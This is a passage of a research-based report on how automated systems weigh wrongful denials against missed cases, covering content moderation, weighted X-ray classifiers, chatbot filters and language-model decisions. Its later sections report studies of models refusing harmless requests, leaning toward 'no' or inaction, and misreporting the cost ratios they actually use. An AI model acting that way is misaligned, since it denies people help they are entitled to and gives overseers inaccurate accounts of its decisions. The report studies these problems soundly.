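| LLaVA | 73% | 75% | 1% | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen | 77% | 58% | 4% | 36% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 80% | 17% | 22% | 16% | 21% |

Qwen and GPT-5.1 are only three percentage points apart in accuracy, but Qwen missed more than three times as many hateful memes as GPT-5.1, while GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged more than five times as many neutral ones as Qwen. In a set of 1,000 similar memes, about 350 of them hateful, GPT-5.1 would catch about 144 more hateful memes than Qwen but wrongly remove 117 more neutral ones. GPT-5.1 would therefore do less harm unless a wrongful removal is more than 1.2 times as bad as a miss.

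On a real platform the choice could easily go the other way. If only 1% of posts were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, GPT-5.1 would catch 41 more hateful posts in every 10,000 and wrongly remove about 1,780 more harmless ones. A platform should then prefer it only if a miss is more than 43 times as bad as a wrongful removal. (The collection is deliberately difficult, so error rates on everyday posts would probably be lower.)

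Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the finer labels made the open models' errors more balanced. The gap between the miss rate and the rate of wrongful flags fell from 74 percentage points to 42 for LLaVA, and from 54 to 28 for Qwen. This conclusion calls for some caution because the models predicted hatefulness in one case and intolerance in the other, and the two labels disagree on 11% of memes. But GPT-5.1's balance was the same on both, which suggests that the change of target does not fully explain the improvement.

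Another doubt is that part of Qwen's improvement may come from training on more data. Its error rates on intolerance imply an accuracy of about 81%, which is its score after training on the old and new labels together. With the new labels alone, it scored 76%.

Balanced error rates are also a questionable goal. If 1% of posts are hateful, equal error rates for hateful and harmless posts produce 99 wrongful removals for every miss. The better finding is that only 35% of the politically intolerant memes counted as hateful under the old label, compared with 92% of the racist ones. A model trained on that label could match it perfectly and still leave up calls to eliminate political opponents.

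### Appeals from both sides

Users' complaints under the DSA can expose both errors, whereas appeals in Medicare reveal only wrongful denials. A person can complain when a platform removes their post and also when it refuses to act on their report that a post is illegal.

These figures can't give an error rate, for the reasons that applied to Medicare, but Agarwal and colleagues show that they can prove a platform has missed an accuracy target. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be mistaken, then makes 1,000,000 removals and reverses 47,000 of them on appeal. If every reversal corrected an error, at least 4.7% of the removals were mistaken. The platform has broken its promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were undeserved, for example because they were goodwill gestures. The same reasoning applies to violations that the platform's filters miss. If users'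 reports lead it to remove 140,000 posts that the filters had passed, the filters caught at most 87.7% of violations, even if all million of their own removals were correct. The paper is theoretical and includes no test of an actual platform. Agarwal and colleagues add that the DSA doesn't oblige any platform to announce a target in advance, so there is usually no promise to check.

Users have challenged 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own appeals since the DSA took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

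Appeals Centre Europe is one of these bodies. People and organizations in the EU can use it free of charge to dispute decisions by six platforms, including those three and YouTube. Speakers must dispute a removal within six months. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026.

| What the user disputed | Cases in which the Centre saw the content | Platform overturned |
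|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove a post | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

These cases are a small part of the Centre's work. In 72% of its decisions, the platform never supplied the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. Users won 88% of all decisions, including these defaults, but a default ruling shows only that the platform did not cooperate.

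Winning a dispute may also change little, because the decisions are not binding and take an average of 65 days, by which time most people who were going to see a post have seen it. Three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 disputes about posts that platforms had left up, mainly hate speech. The Centre agreed with them 68% of the time but knows of only a handful of cases in which the platform then acted. One of the groups, digiQ, reported mostly posts in Slovak and won 84% of the disputes in which the Centre saw the content.

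The home-care section reduced the cost of a wrongful denial by the share of harm that appeals undo. Moderation needs a second reduction, for the harm that users' reports undo. If u is the first share and d the second, a platform should leave a post up when

q > C_WA(1 − d) / [C_WA(1 − d) + C_WD(1 − u)],

where q is the probability that the post is permitted. Suppose the two errors are equally harmful. If appeals undo 30% of the harm from wrongful removals and reports undo 10% of the harm from misses, the platform should remove any post that is more than 44% likely to break the rules. If the two shares are the other way round, it should require 56%.

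Meta's plan to wait for reports of lesser violations therefore makes sense where reports work quickly. People will often report an insult posted under someone's photo, but probably not a racist post in a group whose members all agree with it.

### Whether child abuse material justifies a different ratio

Few people would weigh missed violations against wrongful removals the same way for child sexual abuse material as for rude comments. Each new viewer of abuse material harms the child again, while a parent whose beach photo is wrongly hidden usually loses little. If leaving abuse material up is 50 times as bad as wrongly hiding a photo, a platform should hide anything with more than about a 2% chance (1/51) of being abuse material.

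But abusive images are also extremely rare. Suppose users upload 100 million images, 1,000 of which show abuse. A filter that catches 99% of the abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 990 abusive images and about 100,000 innocent ones. Hiding all of them for an hour might be acceptable, but it would be unacceptable to treat everyone who uploaded the innocent ones as a suspected abuser.

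Platforms also report such images. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's services sent over 2.6 million reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such cases, and over 2 million of them concerned photos and videos. Meta's integrity reports give these totals but include no estimate of how many were mistaken. If 1% were, that would be over 26,000 mistaken reports. Someone wrongly reported may lose their account, along with years of email and photos, or have to explain themselves to the police.

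Recourse is also weakest in cases involving child sexual abuse material. Appeals Centre Europe does not accept disputes about it. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that people can appeal "unless there are extreme safety concerns", an exception that may well cover these cases.

The severity of the category therefore justifies a low bar for hiding an image, but not for every later step. If, for example, falsely accusing someone is 4 times as bad as failing to report a real offender, a platform should be 80% sure before it reports anyone. US law obliges companies to report apparent abuse material, so they can't wait for near-certainty. They can hide an image at once and have a trained person review it before closing the account or making a report. Human review would clear most of the 100,000 innocent images, though the work is distressing and reviewers make mistakes too. A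 reviewer will eventually misread a photo that a father took of his sick child for a doctor, so users also need a person to appeal to.

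## An X-ray experiment on training with unequal error costs

A platform that hides an image at a 2% chance of abuse, but reports the uploader only at 80%, weighs false alarms against misses differently in each decision. One model can serve both decisions if it outputs a probability and the platform sets the thresholds afterwards. Developers often build a weighting into the model's training instead. They reason that if missing a pneumonia on a chest X-ray is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they should train the model to count it as 99 times as bad.

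*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule on two image tasks. Models trained without the cost ratio and adjusted for it afterwards did better than models trained with it, even on the weighted measure that the latter were trained to minimize.

### Two places to put a cost ratio

For each X-ray, a classifier outputs a probability for every possible diagnosis. The training program then calculates a loss, which is larger when the probability for the correct diagnosis is lower, and adjusts the classifier slightly to reduce it. The usual loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability for the correct diagnosis. If a patient has pneumonia, the loss is 0.11 when the classifier's probability for pneumonia is 90%, and 2.3 when it is 10%.

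Weighted training multiplies the loss on every pneumonia image by 99. Underestimating the probability of pneumonia then increases the loss far more than overestimating it, so the model learns to output inflated probabilities, and the developer can keep the usual threshold of 0.5.

The alternative is to train on the ordinary loss and apply the cost ratio later, when setting the decision threshold. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as treating someone who doesn't have it, a doctor should treat anyone with more than a 1% chance of pneumonia.

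On paper, the two methods lead to the same decisions. If q is the real probability of pneumonia, the output that minimizes the weighted loss is

p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q).

This output equals 0.5 when q is 0.01, so both methods treat the same patients. A 10% chance of pneumonia gives an output of 92%, and a 50% chance gives 99%.

The figure of 99 reflects the rarity of pneumonia in the data more than a medical judgment. *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) explains that CheXNet, an influential X-ray network from 2017, gave pneumonia about 99% of the weight because only 1.3% of its images showed the disease. Developers often give a rare class extra weight so that the model doesn't answer "no pneumonia" every time. Radiologists seem to use a much lower ratio. *Roy Models* (Autor, 2026), a set of lecture slides, summarizes a study by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu of 3,199 radiologists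 in US veterans' hospitals. On average, the radiologists behaved as if a missed pneumonia was 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, which implies treating a patient when the chance of pneumonia is at least 13%.

### What the experiment compared

The X-ray task used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images with automatically generated labels for 14 chest diseases. Autor and colleagues kept the 91,324 images that had a single label, counting "no finding" as a label, and trained a 121-layer network to choose among the labels. About 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia.

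For the second task, they used a vision transformer, a network from the same family as today's language models, to sort small photographs from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They gave the extra weight to the hardest category in each collection, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

The researchers trained each model five times with the weighted loss and five times with the ordinary loss, because results vary by chance between runs. They scaled the weights so that a model that always predicted the base rates would have the same loss under both methods. For the models trained with the ordinary loss, they multiplied the predicted probability of pneumonia by 99 and rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. They then compared the two methods by weighted loss on test images.

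| Category given extra weight | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in decision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
| All X-ray labels, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 4.0% |
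| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

In the pneumonia task, adjusting afterwards gave a lower weighted loss than weighted training in every run and after every epoch (a full pass through the training images). The worst of its five runs had a loss of 0.755, compared with 0.796 for the best run of weighted training. The two methods' ranges of losses were also separate in every other task except infiltration, where they overlapped slightly.

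The decision score resembles accuracy on the final diagnoses, except that in the pneumonia task each correctly diagnosed pneumonia counts 99 times. The advantage was smaller and less regular on this score, because a better probability changes a diagnosis only if it changes which label ranks first. The test set also contained only about 55 pneumonia images, so a few of them could shift the score noticeably. The 27% improvement for cats was relative to a very small loss, and it barely affected the decisions.

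Without an adjustment for the cost ratio, the ordinary model did worse on the weighted measures than the model with weighted training.

The exact figures are best read with some caution. Each comes from the point in training when a run did best on the test images. This makes both methods look better than they would in practice, because a hospital could not choose when to stop training that way. Both methods also used standard settings, so tuning the weighted training separately might narrow the gap.

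### Learning to tell cases apart and choosing how to label them

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things the model learns in training: how to tell sick patients from healthy ones, and which label to choose when it is unsure. Heavy weighting corrects the choice of label, but it makes the loss fall less when the model gets better at telling patients apart.

Radiologists differ in both caution and skill. A cautious radiologist diagnoses pneumonia more often than a less cautious colleague of equal skill, and so misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms. A more skilled radiologist can make fewer errors of both kinds. In the veterans' hospitals, the radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more of it, which differences in caution alone can't explain. Autor says weighted training, which is meant to make a model more cautious, can make it less skilled.

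With two classes, the average weighted loss for a group of patients who each have probability q of pneumonia is

L(q) = −w₁ q ln(p) − w₂ (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

where p is the inflated output given by the formula above. For a 99 to 1 ratio, let w₁ be 1.98 and w₂ be 0.02, so that the weights average 1. In ordinary training both weights are 1 and p equals q.

Suppose the model cannot yet tell apart a group of patients, half of whom have pneumonia. It then learns to split them into two equal groups with pneumonia rates of 10% and 90%. The ordinary loss falls from 0.693 to 0.325. The weighted loss falls only from 0.056 to 0.039, because under that loss the model was already outputting 99% for everyone and most of its outputs hardly need to change.

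| What the model learns | Fall in ordinary loss | Fall in weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| To divide a group with a 50% rate into halves with 10% and 90% | 0.368 | 0.017 |
| To divide a group with a 1% rate into halves with 0% and 2% | 0.0070 | 0.0087 |

Weighting shrinks the benefit of the first lesson by 95%, but a doctor with a 1% threshold doesn't need that lesson, since patients at 10% and 90% both get treatment. The second lesson affects who gets treatment, and the weighted loss rewards it slightly more with these weights. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive to learn is stronger at extreme probabilities, so weighting might work well where the early stages of learning are very easy.

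So the reason the weighted models did worse is not obvious from the formula. Perhaps a network has to learn what an obvious pneumonia looks like before it can recognize a faint one, and the weighted loss does little to teach it this. The results are consistent with that explanation, but the experiment measured how well the models performed, not how they learned.

Statistical noise could also be responsible. Roughly 190 pneumonia images carried almost a quarter of the total weight in the X-ray training set, so their quirks would have heavily influenced the model. In the cat task, the weighting left the other nine categories with about 8% of the weight. Autor and colleagues consider the related explanation that unweighted estimates are more precise, but reject it because the unadjusted ordinary model lost to the weighted one. However, the unadjusted outputs ignore the cost ratio, so they would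 do badly on a weighted measure however precise they were.

### Where weighting helps

Elkan preferred moving the threshold because he expected rebalancing to make little difference, whereas the X-ray experiment found that weighting did harm. He based this expectation on how older methods work. A Bayesian classifier, for example, learns the features of each class separately, so changing the mix of examples changes only its estimate of the base rate.

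Weighting helps more clearly when a model is too simple for its data. A straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and weights can move the errors to where they matter least. Byrd and Lipton (2018) use this example in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* to contrast simple models with large networks, which can often fit every training example, so the trade-off doesn't arise.

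*Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, by Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, has the broadest comparison, with nine datasets on fraud, lending, marketing and customer cancellations. It measures savings on a scale where 1 means perfect decisions and 0 means doing no better than treating everyone the same way. The cost-based threshold in the table varies with the money at stake in each case.

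| Model | Ordinary training, threshold 0.5 | Ordinary training, cost-based threshold | Weighted training, threshold 0.5 | Weighted training, cost-based threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Neural network | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Only logistic regression, the simplest of the three models, gained from including costs in training, and only slightly. Training it with a loss function that directly minimized expected cost raised its savings to 0.38. Ignoring costs completely, as in the first column, and counting them twice, as in the last, were much bigger mistakes. A weighted model's scores are already inflated, so applying a cost-based threshold to them exaggerates the cost ratio. Recalibrating those scores before applying the threshold brought savings back to 0.36 or 0.37.

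Rare classes cause a different problem. Elkan notes that when one class is rare, a standard program for building decision trees often prunes the tree until it gives every case the same answer. Moving the threshold can't help then, because every case has the same score. Rebalancing the data might help, but Elkan's remedy was to stop pruning and smooth the probability estimates.

Some apparent successes of weighting depend on using a threshold of 0.5. In a simulated example from *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025), weighting improved balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal importance, but the weighted and unweighted models both used that threshold. The unweighted model gave most members of the rare class low probabilities, so lowering its threshold would also have caught more of them.

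### Calibration as a condition for moving the threshold

A threshold calculated from costs is only right if the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a benefits agency approves anyone with at least a 20% chance of being eligible, and its model gives a score of 15% to applicants who are paid in cash. If 30% of those applicants are eligible, the agency will refuse them all even though their actual chance is above the threshold. A model can be calibrated across all applicants and still make this mistake for one group, so the agency has to check calibration for each group separately.

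Weighting usually makes calibration worse. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, trained the pneumonia network with several weights, and its scores matched the real rates of pneumonia only when both classes had equal weight. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), which studied a space launcher, found that weighting and resampling both harmed calibration, while moving the threshold left it unchanged and classified faults best. But *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that class weighting barely affected calibration in ensembles of decision trees, raising the average error from 0.052 to 0.058, while discarding examples of the common class did far more harm.

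A developer with badly calibrated scores can still find a good threshold by trial and error on cases with known outcomes. Elkan suggested this for naive Bayes classifiers, whose probabilities are too extreme but usually rank cases correctly. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) supports the idea, finding across 45 tasks that a model's calibration error barely predicted how much it would gain from such tuning. But the public can't easily interpret a tuned threshold. A threshold of 0.2 on calibrated probabilities implies that a wrongful denial is 4 times as bad as a wrongful approval, but on arbitrary scores it could imply almost any ratio.

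### How far the result applies to benefits and bail

The X-ray network chose among 15 labels, whereas an agency usually decides yes or no. In a yes-or-no version of the pneumonia task, Caplin and colleagues found that heavy weighting hurt performance much less. When both models were judged at 99 to 1, the one trained at that ratio had a loss of 0.01370, and the one trained at 7 to 3 and then adjusted had a loss of 0.01365. The difference was statistically significant but less than half a percent. The comparison did not include an unweighted model.

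Cost ratios for decisions about people also tend to be lower than 99 to 1. At 4 to 1, learning to divide the half-sick group would lower the weighted loss by 0.248, which is a third less than it would lower the ordinary loss. At 99 to 1, it would lower the weighted loss by 95% less than the ordinary loss.

The nine business datasets are a better guide to benefit decisions than photographs of cats because they contain records of customers and transactions. They suggest that an agency loses little or nothing by training on the ordinary loss and setting the threshold afterwards, unless its model is very simple. They don't show that weighted training would make benefit decisions worse.

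In bail cases, nobody can check whether a model's probabilities are right for the people judges detained, and neither method solves this problem. The choice between the methods doesn't arise for Michigan's fraud system or the Arkansas care formula, because both followed fixed rules and had no probabilities to adjust.

### Who can see and change the ratio

The two methods often perform about equally well on yes-or-no decisions, so the stronger reason for a public body to prefer a separate threshold is that other people can examine it. The agency can change the threshold by changing one number, and it can use the same test cases to show lawmakers how many wrongful denials and wrongful approvals each of several thresholds would produce. Changing a ratio built into training requires retraining the model, which an agency that bought its software probably can't do itself.

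A built-in ratio can also mislead the people who use the scores. Imagine a fraud model whose developer weighted fraudulent claims 99 to 1. If r is the training ratio and a is the model's score, the real probability of fraud is about

q = a / (a + r(1 − a)).

A score of 50% then means a 1% chance of fraud. A caseworker who doesn't know about the weighting would think half of these claimants were cheating, when 99 in 100 were honest. The formula, a rearranged version of one from Caplin and colleagues, worked well on the pneumonia network, but using it requires knowing the weight. If a vendor keeps the weight secret, the agency has to work out what the scores mean from cases with known outcomes.

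Even a disclosed weight may not describe the model. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in one direction to 256 to 1 in the other. The weights mattered early on, but after enough training most had no detectable effect. Some common training techniques restored part of the effect, by amounts that had no clear connection to the chosen weight. A contract could therefore specify a ratio of 10 to 1 and the agency could receive a model that treats both errors alike. (The X-ray networks reached their best results within ten epochs, and used one of the techniques that preserve the effect.)

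A separate threshold is also risky because an agency short of money can tighten it quickly. Publishing each change would make that harder to do quietly. The agency would also have to publish the error rates it measured, since a threshold shows the ratio officials intended but not how well the model distinguishes eligible from ineligible people.

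## Language models deciding when errors have unequal costs

An agency can publish the threshold of a single-purpose classifier, but a general-purpose language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, may not have one. A caseworker can paste in an application and ask whether to approve it, and the model will usually answer even if nobody has told it how to weigh wrongful denials against wrongful approvals. The model's tendency to approve or deny then becomes the agency's policy, although no official chose it.

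### Unstated priorities in emergency triage

In early 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, on judging how urgently patients in written cases needed care. If a referral to an emergency department counts as approval, the service wrongly denied 52% of the emergencies and wrongly approved about 10% of the other cases. Its accuracy was still about 85% because only 64 of the 576 cases were emergencies. A service that never referred anyone would have scored 89%.

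In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked whether such failures come from poor medical judgment or from how a model weighs the two errors. They asked several models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. Comparing the two answers shows how much worse a model treats one error than the other. For example, a model that starts referring patients at a 20% probability treats a missed emergency as 4 times as bad as an unnecessary trip.

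All the models were good at ranking patients by risk. Given one emergency and one non-emergency, they assigned the emergency the higher probability at least 95% of the time. But the cost ratios they acted on varied widely between models and changed with how much a model reasoned before answering. Nobody could have predicted these ratios from the models' medical skill.

When the researchers told GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. Moving a threshold should not improve results this much, which suggests that the model did not originally weigh the two errors by any consistent ratio. The researchers acknowledge this. They could not reproduce the service itself because its instructions are secret.

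Other models varied in how well they followed the stated ratio. GPT-5.4 followed it closely even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 adjusted its decisions in the right direction but not far enough when the ratio was extreme, and GPT-5-mini barely adjusted its decisions with its reasoning turned down. An agency that writes "a wrongful denial is four times as bad" into its instructions therefore has to check whether the model's decisions reflect that ratio.

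A model's own account of its cost ratio is unreliable. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave medical cases to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout and asked each model what cost ratio it was using. The reported ratios matched 24% to 58% of each model's decisions, while ratios the researchers inferred from the decisions matched 61% to 82%. Newer models may report their ratios more accurately, but counting their errors on cases with known answers is a safer test.

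### Whether a model acts on its own probabilities

A stated cost ratio is useful only if the model combines it correctly with its estimate of the facts. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tests this step separately. In one case, a university can offer academic support to a 27-year-old student who has no scholarship and has passed none of nine courses. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000.

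Suppose a model puts the chance of dropping out at 40%. The expected cost of offering support is 0.6 × 100 = 60, and the expected cost of withholding it is 0.4 × 1,000 = 400, so the university should offer it. The same is true whenever the chance of dropping out is above 100 / (100 + 1,000), or 9.1%. If the model's estimate is 40% and its decision is to withhold support, the decision is inconsistent with the estimate, whether or not 40% is a good estimate.

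The researchers built 200 such cases from 20 datasets on subjects such as lending, medicine and machine failure. They first asked for a probability, without mentioning costs, and averaged five answers. In a new session, they presented the same facts with costs and asked for both a probability and a decision. The cost ratio ranged from 10 to 1 in one direction to 10 to 1 in the other. The researchers described the costs in eight ways, such as an insurance premium or a bet.

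Researchers tested six small models with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters, the kind an agency might run on its own computers to keep files confidential. When the models answered immediately, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. A coin toss would contradict it half the time. The larger models did hardly any better than the smaller ones.

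Once the costs appeared, the probability estimates also shifted by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond normal random variation, although the facts about the student were the same. Higher stakes should change how a university responds to a 40% risk, but not the estimate of that risk.

Asking the models to reason step by step cut contradictions to between 5% and 8% of decisions for three of the larger models, but the others still contradicted themselves in 15% to 50%. The researchers then fine-tuned all six models, training them further on examples that paired a model's own earlier probability with the decision that followed from it. After learning to write out the calculation, the same three models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of decisions when the costs came in a familiar form.

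The training carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of describing costs. When the test used a type of description left out of training, three of the six models did worse than their untrained versions did with step-by-step reasoning. A model that has learned to compare the costs of two mistakes may therefore decide less well when a caseworker describes the same decision as a choice between a fixed fee and an uncertain payment.

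Coherent decisions can also be badly wrong. A model that put every student's risk at 2% and never offered support would be perfectly coherent, but every student who needed help would go without it. The method does not correct a model's probabilities, so an agency would still have to check their calibration.

### Teaching a model to notice a missing cost

In a second experiment, Yamin and colleagues removed one or both costs from half of the prompts. In the student's case, they replaced the cost of unnecessary support with a sentence saying that the support takes about 45 minutes. The correct response was to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

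Before fine-tuning, models that answered immediately correctly identified what information was missing, or that nothing was missing, in 11% to 43% of cases. Always answering that nothing was missing would have been right half the time. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 85% for one model and to between 93% and 99.7% for the other five.

However, the models that had learned to spot missing costs made more mistakes when all the costs were given. In 12% to 27% of those cases, their decisions contradicted their own probabilities. The researchers therefore used two models, one to check for missing costs and another to decide the complete cases. This was the most accurate arrangement for five of the six model sizes, handling 88% to 99% of cases correctly from start to finish.

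Models also tend to choose an answer when the right one is unavailable. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) took 1,670 questions about which legal ruling supports a passage in a court opinion and removed the correct ruling from the options. Most models still picked a wrong ruling instead of "none of these", and more expensive models were not reliably more cautious.

A model that declines to decide whenever a cost is missing is too cautious. If the student's risk is 40%, support is the better choice as long as unnecessary support costs less than 667, since 0.6 × 667 is 400. A university that doesn't know the exact cost of a few tutoring sessions may well know that it is below 667. A more useful model would give that break-even figure and let the university say whether the cost is above or below it.

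### Capping an error instead of pricing it

People who can't agree on a cost ratio can set a limit on one type of error instead. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) applies this to filters that allow or block chatbot requests when nobody is available to review doubtful ones. System One models output a score between 0 and 1 instead of text, which makes them fast and cheap to run. The operator caps the share of allowed requests that are harmful, for example at 15%. The method then allows as many requests as it can within that cap, without limiting how many harmless requests it blocks.

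The capped figure is the share of approvals that are wrong. It differs from the wrongful-approval rate, which is the share of harmful requests that are approved.

To find a threshold, the method uses requests that people have already labeled as harmful or harmless. It starts with the strictest threshold and counts the requests allowed, N, and the harmful ones among them, K. If the true share of harmful requests were exactly at the cap, α, the chance of seeing K or fewer would be

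p = sum, for k from 0 to K, of (N choose k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k).

If p is 10% or less, the method accepts that threshold and tries a looser one. It stops at the first failure and uses the loosest threshold it accepted. With a 15% cap and 100 allowed requests, a threshold passes if 10 or fewer are harmful. The gap between 10 and 15 allows for chance variation in the sample.

The method guarantees at most a 10% chance of choosing a threshold that breaks the cap. This guarantee holds even if the scores aren't calibrated, which is the method's main advantage over calculating a threshold from costs. If no threshold passes, the filter blocks everything.

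The researchers tried six caps, from 5% to 50%, on 47 combinations of model and dataset. Setting the threshold equal to the cap, which would be safe if the scores were calibrated, broke the cap in 42% of the tests where they could measure this. Choosing a threshold by the error rate observed in the sample, with no margin, broke it in 52%. Their method broke it in 8%, by at most 3.5 percentage points, but found no acceptable threshold in 129 of the 282 tests, including 37 of the 47 at the 5% cap.

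With stricter caps, the filter blocks more harmless requests. The table gives the share of harmless requests it blocked when it used Jev, a System One model from the company Typesafe AI.

| Test set | 5% cap | 10% cap | 15% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (harmful requests) | 22% | 7% | 3% |
| Aegis (harmful requests) | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| S-Labs (attempts to hijack a model) | 70% | 63% | 21% |

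An operator who reports only that "at most 10% of allowed requests are harmful" could be blocking 7% of harmless requests or all of them.

A filter that only has to stay under a cap on errors can also approve cases it would reject if it weighed how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 requests each have a 1% chance of being harmful, and the other 200 each have a 60% chance. If the filter allows all of them, about 128, or 12.8%, will be harmful. That is within a 15% cap because the safer requests bring down the average. But if answering a harmful request is 4 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the filter should block any request more than 20% likely to be harmful, including those 200.

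A limit on the share of approvals that are wrong can lead to too many denials when every case is moderately doubtful. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit and each is 80% likely to qualify. An agency that allows at most 15% of its approvals to be wrong would have to refuse everyone, including about 800 eligible people. If it instead treated a wrongful denial as four times as bad as a wrongful approval, it should approve everyone. The 6% threshold for SNAP payment errors has the same weakness because it doesn't limit wrongful denials.

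The guarantee fails if the requests a filter receives in use differ from the labeled sample. At the 15% cap on WildGuardMix, where 44% of requests are harmful, Jev's results imply that it let through about 18% of the harmful ones. If the harmful share rose to 67% and its error rates stayed the same, 27% of allowed requests would be harmful, well above the cap. If only 1% of requests were harmful, a filter that allowed everything would satisfy the cap.

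Strict caps also require a lot of labeled data. Even if no harmful request gets through, the sample must contain at least 45 allowed requests to support a 5% cap, 230 for a 1% cap, and about 2,300 for a 0.1% cap. Because the cap applies to all approvals together, the error rate could still be much higher for one group or topic.

### Refusals as the everyday case

Most people encounter these errors when a chatbot refuses a harmless request, which is a wrongful denial. A wrongful approval occurs when the chatbot answers a harmful one. AI developers often report the two separately in system cards, the documents they publish with new models, because a model that refused every request would score well on a single combined measure if most of the test requests were harmful.

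The filter tests show how much the rates of wrongful denials and wrongful approvals can differ. The table covers four models on WildGuardMix, each blocking any request with a harm score of 15% or more. The last two columns are calculated from the published results.

| Model | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 31% | 3% | 81% |
| GPT-6-Luna (OpenAI) | 7% | 17% | 88% |
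| Qwen3Guard | 6% | 14% | 90% |
| Solar-Decide | 6% | 26% | 85% |

The same nominal threshold produced very different policies. Jev had the lowest accuracy, but it would do less harm than GPT-6-Luna if allowing a harmful request were more than 2.2 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Many people would accept that ratio for a request to help plan an attack.

As with the hateful memes, the comparison changes when harmful content is rare, as it presumably is in ordinary use. If 1% of requests were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, allowing a harmful request would have to be about 170 times as bad as refusing a harmless one before Jev was the better choice. The right ratio also depends on the subject, and a test that weights all harmful requests equally counts a request for weapon instructions the same as one for a crude joke.

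Messoudi and Mansar list other limits. All their test sets are in English, and the labels reflect particular views about what is harmful. The labels for harmful requests also cover only single messages, so they miss cases where earlier conversation makes an alarming question innocent, such as when a nurse asks about overdose levels after describing a patient.

A refused user is in a better position than most people in this report because the refusal is visible at once and the user can usually explain the purpose of the question or look for the answer elsewhere. But there is rarely anyone to appeal to, and someone using a product that another company built on the model may see only an error message. If a filter silently blocks a document that an agency's software is reading, the applicant who sent it may never find out. People harmed when a model answers a request it should have refused usually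 have no way to contest the answer.

### Evidence that models lean toward "no" or inaction

If nobody states a cost ratio, it matters whether models tend to make one kind of error more than the other. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 recommended inaction more often than people did. The models also answered "no" more often than "yes" when the researchers reworded a question so that the same choice required the opposite answer.

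In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it. The people in the study did not share this preference for "no".

The training that turns a language model into a chatbot may cause both tendencies, though the evidence comes from only one model family, Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that researchers found both tendencies in the chatbot but not in the version that had yet to receive this training.

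*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test for inaction with 218 moral dilemmas and more models. Each dilemma comes in two versions. For example, in one version a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if you ask, and in the other the friend will do it unless you object. Anyone who cares about the outcome should act in one version and not in the other. If a model acts in both versions or in neither, whether the deer lives depends on the wording.

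| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% |
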